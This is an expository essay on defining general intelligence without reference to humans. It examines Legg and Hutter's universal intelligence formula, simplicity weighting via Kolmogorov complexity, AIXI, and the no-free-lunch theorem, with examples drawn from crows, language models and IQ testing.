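# Defining and measuring general intelligence without reference to humans

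## Situations, responses, and where humans enter a definition

General intelligence is the capacity to do well across many different situations, as opposed to skill at one of them. Psychologists developed the idea for people, and its best-known measure, IQ, scores a person by comparison with other people. A smaller body of work, mostly by computer scientists, tries to define the same capacity without that comparison, so that one definition would apply equally to a person, a crow and a computer program. This matters in practice because a standard made for one species may fit others badly. Machines now do much of what once distinguished clever people, yet claims in 2026 that a system has reached "artificial general intelligence" still mostly use human performance as the standard. But people write the definitions, so removing a human choice from one part of a definition may only move it to another.

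### From psychologists' definitions to a general one

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Alfred Binet, who built the first modern intelligence test in 1905, equated intelligence with judgement, which he also described as good sense, initiative and the ability to adapt to circumstances. W. V. Bingham called it "the ability of an organism to solve new problems". David Wechsler, whose tests are still widely used, described it as an individual's ability to "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". Lewis Terman defined it as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking".

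All of these definitions except Terman's describe someone facing an unfamiliar situation with something to gain or lose. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter condensed this idea into the definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat capacities such as reasoning, planning and memory as causes of intelligence and leave them out of the definition, so it allows for a machine that succeeds by some means no human has. They object that Terman's definition only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking.

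The derivation is a little less neutral than it looks. Legg and Hutter based their one-sentence definition on ten others, chosen for their shared perspective, and psychologists wrote most of those ten with people in mind. Still, the resulting definition doesn't mention people.

An *agent* is the system under assessment, described only by how it chooses actions given what it has observed so far. An *environment* is a formal description of a situation that specifies what the agent observes and what reward it gets after each action. A *reward* is a number from the environment that indicates how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses the number of heads. A right guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing.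 If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. A guess of zero or two is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

The definition uses reward because instructions are not always possible. An experimenter can explain the goal to a person but has to steer a dog with treats, and Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that a machine understands language either. They acknowledge that a low score may therefore mean either that the agent could not solve the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

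The word "general" tends to blur two properties of a system. *Level* is the difficulty of the tasks it can do, and *breadth* is the number of different kinds of task it can do at a given level. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played at a very high level but had almost no breadth. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed slightly, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable opponent, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

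### Scores that need a population

IQ was originally the ratio of mental age to actual age, multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since dropped mental age, and a modern score is a position on a bell curve whose average is set at 100. With the standard deviation of 15 common in the United States, a score of 130 is two standard deviations above the average of the comparison group. Such measures are *norm-referenced*, meaning they compare a test-taker with a population rather than measure ability on an absolute scale.

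A score then depends on the population used to set the norms. Terman had to revise Binet's test for use in America because the age norms for French children did not fit American children. Norms also go out of date because average scores have risen by roughly 5 to 25 points a generation, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so the same answers can earn different scores in different decades. Chen (2026) notes in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that test makers must keep adjusting the items or recalculating the average.

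This is a minor problem for people but a nearly fatal one for machines, because it is unclear which machines to average over, as *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) pointed out. Copying one program a million times would shift the average without changing what any program can do. John Burden's *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) adds that researchers do not know whether two AI models belong to the same population because they share a design, training data, or both. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, call a population of models a very volatile reference point because the field moves so fast.

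It is unclear what a machine's score measures when it is placed on a human norm. Raven's matrices, a common IQ item, show a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test taker picks the shape that completes the pattern. In people, success correlates with fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to handle new kinds of problem, but that correlation may not hold for machines. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* recounts that computer models have outscored most humans on these puzzles since the 1990s, after their designers hand-coded much of the problem. It is easy to imagine a program that solves every matrix and can do nothing else.

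The alternative is a criterion-referenced measure, which compares each system with a fixed standard rather than with a population, but somebody then has to choose the standard.

### One test item, given to a person, a crow and a program

A human choice can enter a measure of intelligence in at least four places: the situations it includes, their weights, the interface through which the subject senses and acts, and the unit or pass mark. Analogies alone can illustrate all four, and they are a good choice because they have long been relevant to intelligence research. Charles Spearman, who proposed a general factor of intelligence, put the drawing of relations at the centre of his theory, and researchers now also use analogies to test language models, as *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

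In *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees*, Martin-Ordas (2025) gives a typical verbal example: duck is to duckling as tiger is to what? A person recognizes the relation of parent to offspring, applies it to the tiger and answers "cub". A language model can take the same item unchanged. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave six models 846 word analogies and compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier study.

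A crow needs a different test item. Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, tested two hooded crows that had already learned to match identical pictures. The crows saw a sample card between two covered cups and answered by uncovering one. If the sample showed two shapes of the same size, the correct cover also showed two shapes of the same size, but the shapes were different from those on the sample. In the first session with each kind of stimulus (size, shape and colour), the crows picked the matching pair on 78% of such trials, where guessing would give 50%. The study was small, but both birds stayed above chance over all eight sessions, averaging about 69% and 75%.

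This is the same item only in a thin sense. The researchers kept the comparison of one relation with another but removed words, families and tigers, leaving sameness and difference as the only relations. Somebody had to decide that this still counts as analogy and that analogy belongs in the test. The choice of situations can favour a species as easily as it can handicap one. Critics of earlier work on crows and their relatives objected that much of it tested specialised behaviour, such as food caching in scrub jays, and *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* attributes part of the problem to the lack of an IQ-like test that works across species.

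Even after a test's items are settled, their weights affect the result. In Liu and colleagues' study, American raters judged on a seven-point scale how well each answer to an analogy preserved the relation, and the best model scored 0.18 points higher than people on average. The gap was close to zero for opposites, such as happy and sad, and among the largest for items that link a thing to its state. Given "novice is to inexperience as child is to what?", for example, models tended to answer "immaturity" and people "youth". A test made mostly of opposites would therefore show a tie, and one made mostly of states would show a clearer win for the models, even though the abilities of both stayed the same.

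The interface can distort a test's results in subtler ways. Smirnova and colleagues used cards, cups and mealworms because crows see colour well and like mealworms. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relations far more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a purely visual test would underrate them. A test may underrate programs for similar reasons. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses a dispute over letter-string puzzles, in which one string changes by some rule and the solver applies the rule to another. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires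 counting positions in a list, which those models did badly without a tool for running code.

Whether that reply works depends on whether counting is part of analogical reasoning or a separate obstacle to it. Millière and Rathkopf think it is a separate obstacle, of a kind they call auxiliary demands. They point out that people face the same demand but can look back at the shuffled alphabet, so it hinders them less. They seem right about this puzzle. But no test can measure an ability without some interface, and somebody has to judge where the interface ends and the ability begins.

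Humans also enter a definition when they decide which responses are correct. "Cub" is correct because English speakers agree that it is. For "diary is to person as biography is to what?", people answered "author" and models answered "subject", and the raters did not consistently prefer either reading of the relation. In the crows' relational trials, both cups held food because the researchers did not want to teach the behaviour they were testing for. The birds were therefore rewarded whichever cup they chose, and only the experimenters' scoring separated correct choices from incorrect ones. Anyone who measured success by reward alone would have given every choice full marks.

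Some human choices in a measure are harmless. Romero and colleagues observe that units of measurement generally rest on consensus, and give the example of horsepower, which began with horses and now describes the power a light bulb needs. A measure is *anthropocentric* here if it depends on human abilities, interests or senses in a way that would bias a comparison with other systems. A unit that people agreed on can avoid this bias, but a score that depends on what American raters think of "monarch" as against "king" probably cannot.

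François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) goes further, arguing that the idea of a valid measure of intelligence makes sense only within a frame of human values. IQ testing gives this view some support, because psychologists validate a test partly by checking that it predicts things people care about, such as success at school. School success can't be used to validate a test for animals. Legg and Hutter consider using survival or number of offspring instead, and remark that bacteria might then come out as the most intelligent life on earth.

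### Definitions and tests

The psychologist Edwin Boring proposed defining intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter separate the definition of intelligence from the tests for it, and they argue for this by comparison with randomness. Mathematicians can define randomness precisely. An infinite sequence of digits is random if it has no regularity that would allow a significantly shorter description. No one can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a battery of statistical tests, and a sequence that passes may still follow a rule the tests did not detect. The US standards agency NIST, which publishes a widely known battery, warns that no set of statistical tests can absolutely certify a random number generator for a particular use.

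If we defined randomness as passing the battery, an engineer could build a perfectly regular sequence that passes every test, and it would count as random. Boring's proposal has the same flaw, since it would count the program that solves only IQ items as intelligent. Legg and Hutter conclude that a definition should capture the concept as cleanly as possible, and that tests should be imperfect estimates which researchers keep improving. Their formula for universal intelligence is such a definition, since no computer can calculate its exact value.

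The comparison with randomness supports keeping the definition of intelligence separate from tests for it. It gives much weaker support to any particular definition, because mathematicians have a precise account of randomness to fall back on when a test fails, and nobody has an equally well-established account of intelligence.

### What makes one definition better than another

If no definition is simply true, we need another way to choose between them. Chen borrows one from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar confusion over the word "probability". Carnap held that when a scientist replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one, it is useful to ask whether the replacement is more satisfactory than its rivals, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is correct. He gave four criteria for comparing them.

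The new concept should be similar to ordinary use. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and easy to measure, but it wouldn't match what people mean by the word. The concept should also be exact, which for Chen includes meaning the same thing for humans and machines. "Memory" fails because we can add more of it to a computer but not to a person. A definition should also be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it helps scientists formulate general laws. Chen judges this by whether researchers can test it at reasonable cost and whether the test results carry over to the outside world. Simplicity comes last and matters mainly as a tie-breaker.

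Chen wants a definition with no serious deficiency on any of the four criteria, and IQ does not meet that standard. IQ has been very fruitful for research on people, but as a universal definition it leaves out infants, cats and anyone else who cannot read the questions. A machine's IQ score may also be a poor guide to how it performs on other tasks, especially if its training data contained similar questions.

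The similarity criterion reintroduces a reference to humans, because the ordinary use of the word "intelligent" developed around people. Chen accepts this and wants the word to mean the same in "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one" as in "she is more intelligent than he". Carnap allows a definition to depart further from ordinary use. Zoologists narrowed the everyday notion of a fish to exclude whales, which benefited biology. A definition of intelligence could likewise start from human usage and depart from it in surprising ways, as long as it still covers most of the familiar cases.

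Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition does well on similarity and simplicity but falls short on exactness. Chen warns against definitions that rely on words like "broad" and "complex", which readers can interpret as they please. The phrase "a wide range of environments" has the same problem until someone specifies which environments it includes and how much each counts.

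## Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter make "a wide range of environments" exact by including every environment that a computer could simulate and giving the simpler ones more weight. An agent's *universal intelligence* is the sum, over all these environments, of the total reward it can expect in each one multiplied by that environment's weight. Legg and Hutter had already stated the one-sentence definition in a two-page paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). In the 2007 article, they build the formula from it piece by piece.

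### The agent and the environment

The agent and the environment take turns, each sending symbols from a finite list, and every reward is a fraction from 0 to 1. The record of everything sent so far is the *history*. In a short history of the Two Coins Game, the agent might guess one head, see two heads and get no reward. It might then guess one head again, see one head and get a reward of 1.

The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for any history. A player who always guesses one head gives that guess a probability of 1 whatever the history. A player who adapts to biased coins changes the probabilities as results come in. The rule can use the whole history, and it doesn't matter how the agent arrives at its probabilities. Legg and Hutter allow for a function that no computer could calculate, or "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard".

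The environment, written μ, is a rule of the same kind. It takes the history and the agent's latest action and gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. For the Two Coins Game, the rule sets the odds of winning with each guess. Because the rewards are part of the environment, specifying an environment also specifies the task. For example, a chess test is an environment that rewards winning at chess.

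### Total reward as the measure of success

Which agent earns more total reward can depend on when we stop counting. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. The other explores for 80 rounds, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds it trails by about 900 to 936.

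Researchers usually handle this with a discount rate, which gives each round's reward a fixed fraction of the previous round's weight. At a rate of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 ten rounds away and about 0.004 a hundred rounds away, so the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter reject any fixed rate because for every planning horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition with no adjustable setting.

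Their solution is to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then simply its expected total reward:

V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The Two Coins Game as first described breaks this rule, because a player who keeps playing wins money without limit. We can fix this by making the prize 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, so that winning every round would earn a total of 1. With fair coins, the value of always guessing one head is then 0.5, and the value of always guessing zero is 0.25.

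With this repair, the environment determines how much early rewards count relative to later ones. Suppose each coin lands heads nine times in ten, so two heads come up 81% of the time and one head 18%. A slow learner guesses one head for ten rounds and two heads from then on. If the prizes halve each round, less than a thousandth of the total is left when it switches, and it scores about 0.18, nearly the same as if it had never switched. If the prizes instead shrink as 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which also add up to 1, an eleventh of the total is left after ten rounds, and the same learner scores about 0.24.

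The set of environments includes both versions of the game. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) argues that the set therefore represents every possible preference about timing. That is true, but how much patience counts in the final score now depends on the weight given to environments where rewards come later.

### Which environments count

Legg and Hutter include only computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. They reject the widest possible set, which would contain every probability rule of this form, because most of those rules have no finite description. No computer could run a test in an environment without one, and most such environments would have too little structure for an agent to learn anything.

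This still allows for chance. A very short program can compute the probabilities of fair coin tosses, even though no program can predict the results, so the Two Coins Game qualifies. The set also has no upper limit on complexity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, points out that the set is much broader than those machine learning usually works with. Environments in the set may have rules that change over time, mistakes that can't be undone, and other agents, including ones the agent has to cooperate with.

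### Kolmogorov complexity and the weights

The environments cannot all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Equal weights above zero would add up to infinity, and if every weight were zero, no environment would count.

Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that when several explanations fit everything an agent has seen, it should prefer the simplest. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. On IQ tests, only 10 is correct, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that people consider it intelligent to use Occam's razor. Their intelligence formula contains no reference to humans, but this step in its justification relies partly on human opinion about good reasoning.

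An agent can reason well and still fail. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth round. A sensible player has learned by then to say "Yes" every time and dies, while a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for using Occam's razor, even if doing so leads to disaster in some environments.

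Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A typical random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The complexity of an environment is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. Program lengths depend on the *reference machine*, in effect the programming language, and changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

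An environment of complexity K gets the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. If a program is written by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing one particular 10-bit program is likewise 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Legg and Hutter use a type of machine on which no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen confirm that the infinite sum is finite by comparing it with Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program written by coin tosses eventually stops.

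Universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Every score therefore lies between 0 and 1.

### Why the weight ignores difficulty

The formula gives more weight to simpler environments, but these are not necessarily easier. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment that always gives the maximum reward. An agent could hardly predict what it will observe next, but it can succeed by doing nothing. They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, so this environment is trivially easy by their definition.

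The Two Coins Game also shows that a more complex environment need not be harder. Suppose the chance of heads is close to 0.9, and the game's program has to specify it to a thousand arbitrary decimal places. These digits add more than 3,000 bits to the environment's complexity, which makes its weight negligible. But the best policy is still to guess two heads every time, so the game is no harder. A simple environment can also be hard. The rules of Go are short, but nobody has found a short recipe for playing it well.

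The formula weights environments by their complexity because Occam's razor concerns which description of the world is likely to be true, not how hard it is to do well in that world. If a simple environment and a complex one both always give the maximum reward, they are equally easy, but the simple one is still more probable under Occam's razor. In his thesis, Legg acknowledges that this is "a fairly strict interpretation of Occam's razor". He thinks that weighting environments by the complexity of their simplest good solution "may have some merit", and notes that a similar rule can work well for combining predictions from several forecasting methods. That rule would produce a different measure of intelligence, even with the same set of environments.

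### A sum over three environments

No one can write out the full sum, but three imaginary environments can show how it behaves. The specialist in this table is perfect in the most complex environment and useless in the other two. The simple learner does fairly well in those two and badly in the most complex one.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Simple learner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
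| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **about 0.001** | **about 0.275** |

The learner gets 0.2 from environment A, 0.075 from B and about 0.0001 from C, so its total is nearly 300 times the specialist's. A plain average of the three values would also put the learner ahead, but only by 0.5 to 0.33. Most of the gap therefore comes from the weights. Even an agent that scored 0.004 in environment A and 0 elsewhere would narrowly beat the specialist.

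Real tasks have much longer descriptions than these. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ to an agent's score.

### How the formula ranks agents

Legg and Hutter check the formula by applying it to a series of agents, from one that acts at random to one that no other agent could beat. They want the formula's ranking to match our sense of which agents are more intelligent. Most of these comparisons are informal arguments, though the wording sometimes makes them sound more rigorous.

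Legg and Hutter expect an agent that acts at random to score very low, since it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. Its score won't be exactly zero, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. They base this on what typically happens and don't calculate a score. Alexander and Pedersen report that Alexander and Hutter later gave the first explicit score for any computable agent, which was 0. That score applies to a version of the measure that allows negative rewards, on a reference machine where every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image, in which all gains become losses. An agent that ignores its rewards, as a random one does, loses in each mirror image exactly what it gains in the original, so the two cancel out.

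Deep Blue has a very high value in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else, so Legg and Hutter conclude that its universal intelligence is very low. In an interview with The World of Intelligence (2005), a French magazine, they said this fitted their view of intelligence as a strong ability to adapt. In his thesis, Legg points out that a program that can only learn to predict endless sequences of all 0s or all 1s would outscore Deep Blue, because those sequences have very short descriptions. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but replies that these extreme cases arise only with artificial systems, since any person who can play chess can also spot a row of zeros. This doesn't help much, because artificial systems are what the formula is supposed to measure.

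The next agent keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Legg and Hutter say that this table learner beats the random agent in almost all environments, but they do not prove it, and one of their examples seems to be an exception. In that environment the agent can go up or down, and it gets a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The table learner tends to repeat whichever action was rewarded first, so it alternates much less often than an agent choosing at random.

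A third agent keeps a table covering its last two actions, observations and rewards, so it can learn that alternating its actions brings reward. Legg and Hutter reason that it can adapt to every pattern the first table learner can, and must therefore score higher in general. That doesn't quite follow, because a larger table takes longer to fill, and a slower learner misses early rewards, which in many environments make up most of the total. The agent with more memory probably scores higher overall, but showing this would require weighing its losses against its gains, which they do not do.

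Both table learners consider only the next reward, so they do poorly in a game based on a playground slide. In any round, resting at the bottom gives a sixteenth of the reward for sliding down. Climbing gives no reward, but in the next round the agent slides down whatever action it chooses. All rewards halve from one round to the next, but climbing and then sliding still gives more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb. Legg and Hutter again infer that this agent scores higher overall because it does well in this environment and its method is closer to what the formula measures.

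Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher. They cannot place humans on the scale either. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, and say it would take experiments to find out.

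### AIXI as the upper bound

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, provably achieves the highest possible score for a given reference machine. It starts by assigning every computable environment a probability based on the environment's simplicity, and it updates these probabilities after every observation and reward. Before each action, it considers all possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

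The proof uses the fact that the weighted sum in the formula equals the reward an agent can expect in an environment drawn at random with probability 2^(−K). AIXI is by definition the agent that maximizes this expected reward. The original AIXI discounted future rewards, so Legg first removes the discounting and then describes the modified agent as the most intelligent "by construction".

AIXI's top score is therefore no evidence that the formula captures intelligence. Legg and Hutter derived the formula from a ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. Legg recognises this problem, so his thesis starts from existing definitions of intelligence and works towards the formula. The case for the formula depends on the argument from existing definitions and on how sensibly the formula ranks agents.

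AIXI is the best agent on the weighted average, but other agents can beat it in particular environments. Genewein and colleagues note that a large neural network may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, although AIXI must eventually overtake it as the set of tasks grows broader. They add that a fair comparison with a trained language model requires an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

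Legg and Hutter made a stronger claim in 2007, which later work showed was too strong, that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes earlier results by Laurent Orseau showing that AIXI does not eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter found that without further assumptions about the reference machine, there is no guarantee that AIXI succeeds even in several standard classes of simpler problems.

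AIXI explores too little. It tries an unfamiliar action only if the action looks worthwhile under its current beliefs, so with bad initial weights it may never collect the evidence that would correct them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can reduce the problem, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent might eventually succeed in more environments than AIXI, but it could not get a higher universal intelligence score, because the formula measures expected reward under a particular set of weights, and an agent can maximise that without mastering every environment it could.

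### What the formula achieves

Universal intelligence is an absolute scale that covers everything from random behaviour to AIXI. Unlike an IQ score, an agent's score doesn't depend on how other agents perform.

Two agents that behave very differently can still have the same universal intelligence. Alexander and Pedersen describe a "Garden of Eden" where an agent loses its entire reward if it ever takes a forbidden action. One agent takes that action 1% of the time and another takes it 99% of the time. Over infinitely many rounds both are certain to take it eventually, so both have an expected reward of 0. Alexander and Pedersen choose the reference machine very carefully so that all the other environments cancel out, which makes the two agents' universal intelligence equal.

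The formula also places no limits on an agent's internal workings. Only behaviour affects the score, so a gigantic lookup table would score the same as a clever algorithm that behaved identically. Legg and Hutter likewise treat consciousness, creativity and understanding as relevant only if they affect performance in some environment.

The formula does not refer to human senses, language or culture. Legg and Hutter base it on computation because every general model of computation proposed so far has turned out to be equally powerful, which suggests that computation is not the product of any one culture. This is a good argument for the set of environments, which is the same in every standard programming language. It is a weaker argument for the weights, because they depend on program lengths, which vary with the language someone chooses.

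### Why no one can calculate a score

Because of this generality, no computer can calculate Υ. To know the exact complexity of an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program that might produce it. Some of those programs run forever without giving an answer, and no general method can identify them all. If we write a program for the Two Coins Game, the game's complexity is at most the length of that program, but we may never know whether a shorter one exists.

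Legg and Veness therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and develop a practical approximation. For the same reason, AIXI cannot be computed exactly. Genewein and colleagues point out that some algorithms that approximate AIXI are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it just to improve at a steady rate.

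Legg and Hutter accept this drawback because they are offering a definition, and they leave a workable test to later research. Even as a definition, it has had limited use in comparing agents, since most of Legg and Hutter's own rankings are informal. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues used the score in a way they call "not literal", to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuous scale extending far beyond the human level. To mark a point on that scale, they define artificial general intelligence as roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

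### If the universe is not computable

The formula counts only computable environments, so it would leave out our world if no program, even in theory, could simulate the probabilities of future events to any desired precision. Some people think no program could, on philosophical grounds such as a belief in free will. Genewein and colleagues mention the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly incomputable physics.

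Legg and Hutter reply that no law of standard physics is incomputable in this sense. Chaotic and quantum systems can be extremely hard to simulate, but a computer with enough time could simulate them. Quantum computers can solve some problems faster than ordinary computers, but an ordinary computer with enough time could compute anything they can. If physicists did discover an incomputable process, Legg and Hutter expect that it would lead to a broader model of computation, which could be the basis for a new version of the formula.

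Their last reply is the most convincing. Since all known physics is computable, a computable approximation of our universe would be very accurate in a huge range of situations even if the universe itself were incomputable. An agent that did well across computable environments would therefore most likely do well in our universe too. An incomputable universe would make the formula incomplete, but we would still have little reason to distrust its scores in ordinary situations.

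Legg and Hutter also describe how the formula could, in principle, provide evidence on the question. If someone proved that no machine we could feasibly build can score above a certain level, and then showed that people do, it would mean that something in human thinking is incomputable and affects how well people perform in practice. They knew of no such limit on machines.

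## How situations are weighted, and whether any weighting is neutral

Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight than complex ones, and that preference needs a defence. The obvious neutral alternative is to weight every environment equally. Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight if the weights must add up to a finite total. A finite number can, but mathematicians have proved that in some important cases every agent then gets the same score.

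### Equal weights

There are eight sequences of three bits: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Suppose an agent sees the first two bits of each and has to predict the last. Each opening pair begins two sequences, one ending in 0 and one in 1, so a fixed rule is right about one and wrong about the other. An agent that predicts 0 after 00, for example, is right about 000 and wrong about 001. Since there are four opening pairs, any fixed rule gets four of the eight sequences right. An agent that expects bits to repeat does no better on average than one that always predicts 1 or one that tosses a coin.

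This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, a proof that all methods perform equally well when every possible problem counts the same. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state it for classification, where a program studies some labelled examples and then labels the rest. If every possible assignment of labels counts equally, every method mislabels the same share of the new items on average, because the labels a program has seen carry no information about the others. The share is 1/2 with two labels and 25/26 with the 26 letters of the alphabet, the same as for blind guessing. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, someone who weighted all possible histories equally would think, after a thousand years of blue skies, that a green sky tomorrow was just as likely as a blue one.

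Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that equal weighting can give all agents the same score, even when they act as well as predict. He used a finite form of universal intelligence in which each environment is a finite table listing the reward, observation and next state for each state and action. He gave all tables with the same number of states equal weight and allowed no environment to return to a state it had left. Under these conditions, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, a random agent and a brilliant one both score 0.5.

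The proof groups tables that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. Because the environment never returns to that state, the agent behaves identically in the grouped tables until it gets there. For every table that gives a reward of 1 at that point, another gives 0 and a third gives 0.5, so nothing the agent has learned can help it.

Hibbard points out that the ban on repeated states, though it looks artificial, also holds in the physical universe, which by the second law of thermodynamics never returns to exactly the same state. People can still learn because similar states of our world tend to behave similarly. Most of the tables in Hibbard's set have no such regularity, and under equal weights they far outweigh the few that do.

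### Simplicity as a replacement

To distinguish between agents, a measure must therefore weight some environments more than others. In the three-bit example, suppose 000 and 111 each get a weight of 1/4 and the other six sequences get 1/12 each. An agent that expects the last bit to repeat the one before it is right two thirds of the time, and an agent that expects a change is right one third of the time. If 010 and 101 get the large weights instead, these success rates are reversed. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that we need a bias but doesn't show which one to choose. Unequal weights aren't sufficient either, because Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that some unequal weightings also give all methods the same score.

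Lattimore and Hutter argue for a bias towards simplicity, using weights that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 for predicting sequences. Like Legg and Hutter's, these weights shrink exponentially with the length of the program. Lattimore and Hutter call this bias universal because it favours structured problems over unstructured ones without preferring one class of structured problem to another. Almost all possible problems have no structure, and they consider those no more interesting than predicting coin tosses. This is reasonable for a learning method, because an agent that fails to predict coin tosses has not shown a lack of intelligence.

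Lattimore and Hutter also prove that simplicity weights do provide a "free lunch". Suppose there are two possible labels and a program has seen the labels of all but a fixed number of items. If there are enough items in total, some method mislabels fewer than half of the rest on average. The proof uses one very simple problem, in which every item has the label 1. That problem keeps at least a fixed share of the weight however many items there are, so a method that has seen only 1s and predicts more of them does slightly better than chance. Lattimore and Hutter rightly call the result "extremely weak", since the advantage is of unknown size and may come from one trivial problem.

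The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. They welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments, but they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, simplicity and complexity coexist throughout nature, as when elementary particles combine into planets and galaxies. They accept that machine learning has good practical reasons to prefer simple models, which can take less computation and generalise better to new data, but those reasons don't require the world to be simple.

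Dominitz and Manski also complain that "simplicity" is a vague word that people interpret in very different ways. This is only half fair to Legg and Hutter, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. Dominitz and Manski's example of particles and galaxies isn't decisive either, since a short program can generate very complicated behaviour. Their demand for a foundation is harder to meet, because Legg and Hutter's own case rests partly on human opinion about good reasoning.

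Favouring simple environments can be defended without making any claim about the world. As Hibbard notes, if infinitely many environments share a finite total, their weights must approach zero as complexity increases. For any given length, only finitely many environments have shorter programs, so every weighting eventually favours the simple over the complex. This argument is solid, but the decline can start at any level of complexity. A weighting could give most of the total to environments with programs around a million bits long and start to decline only after that.

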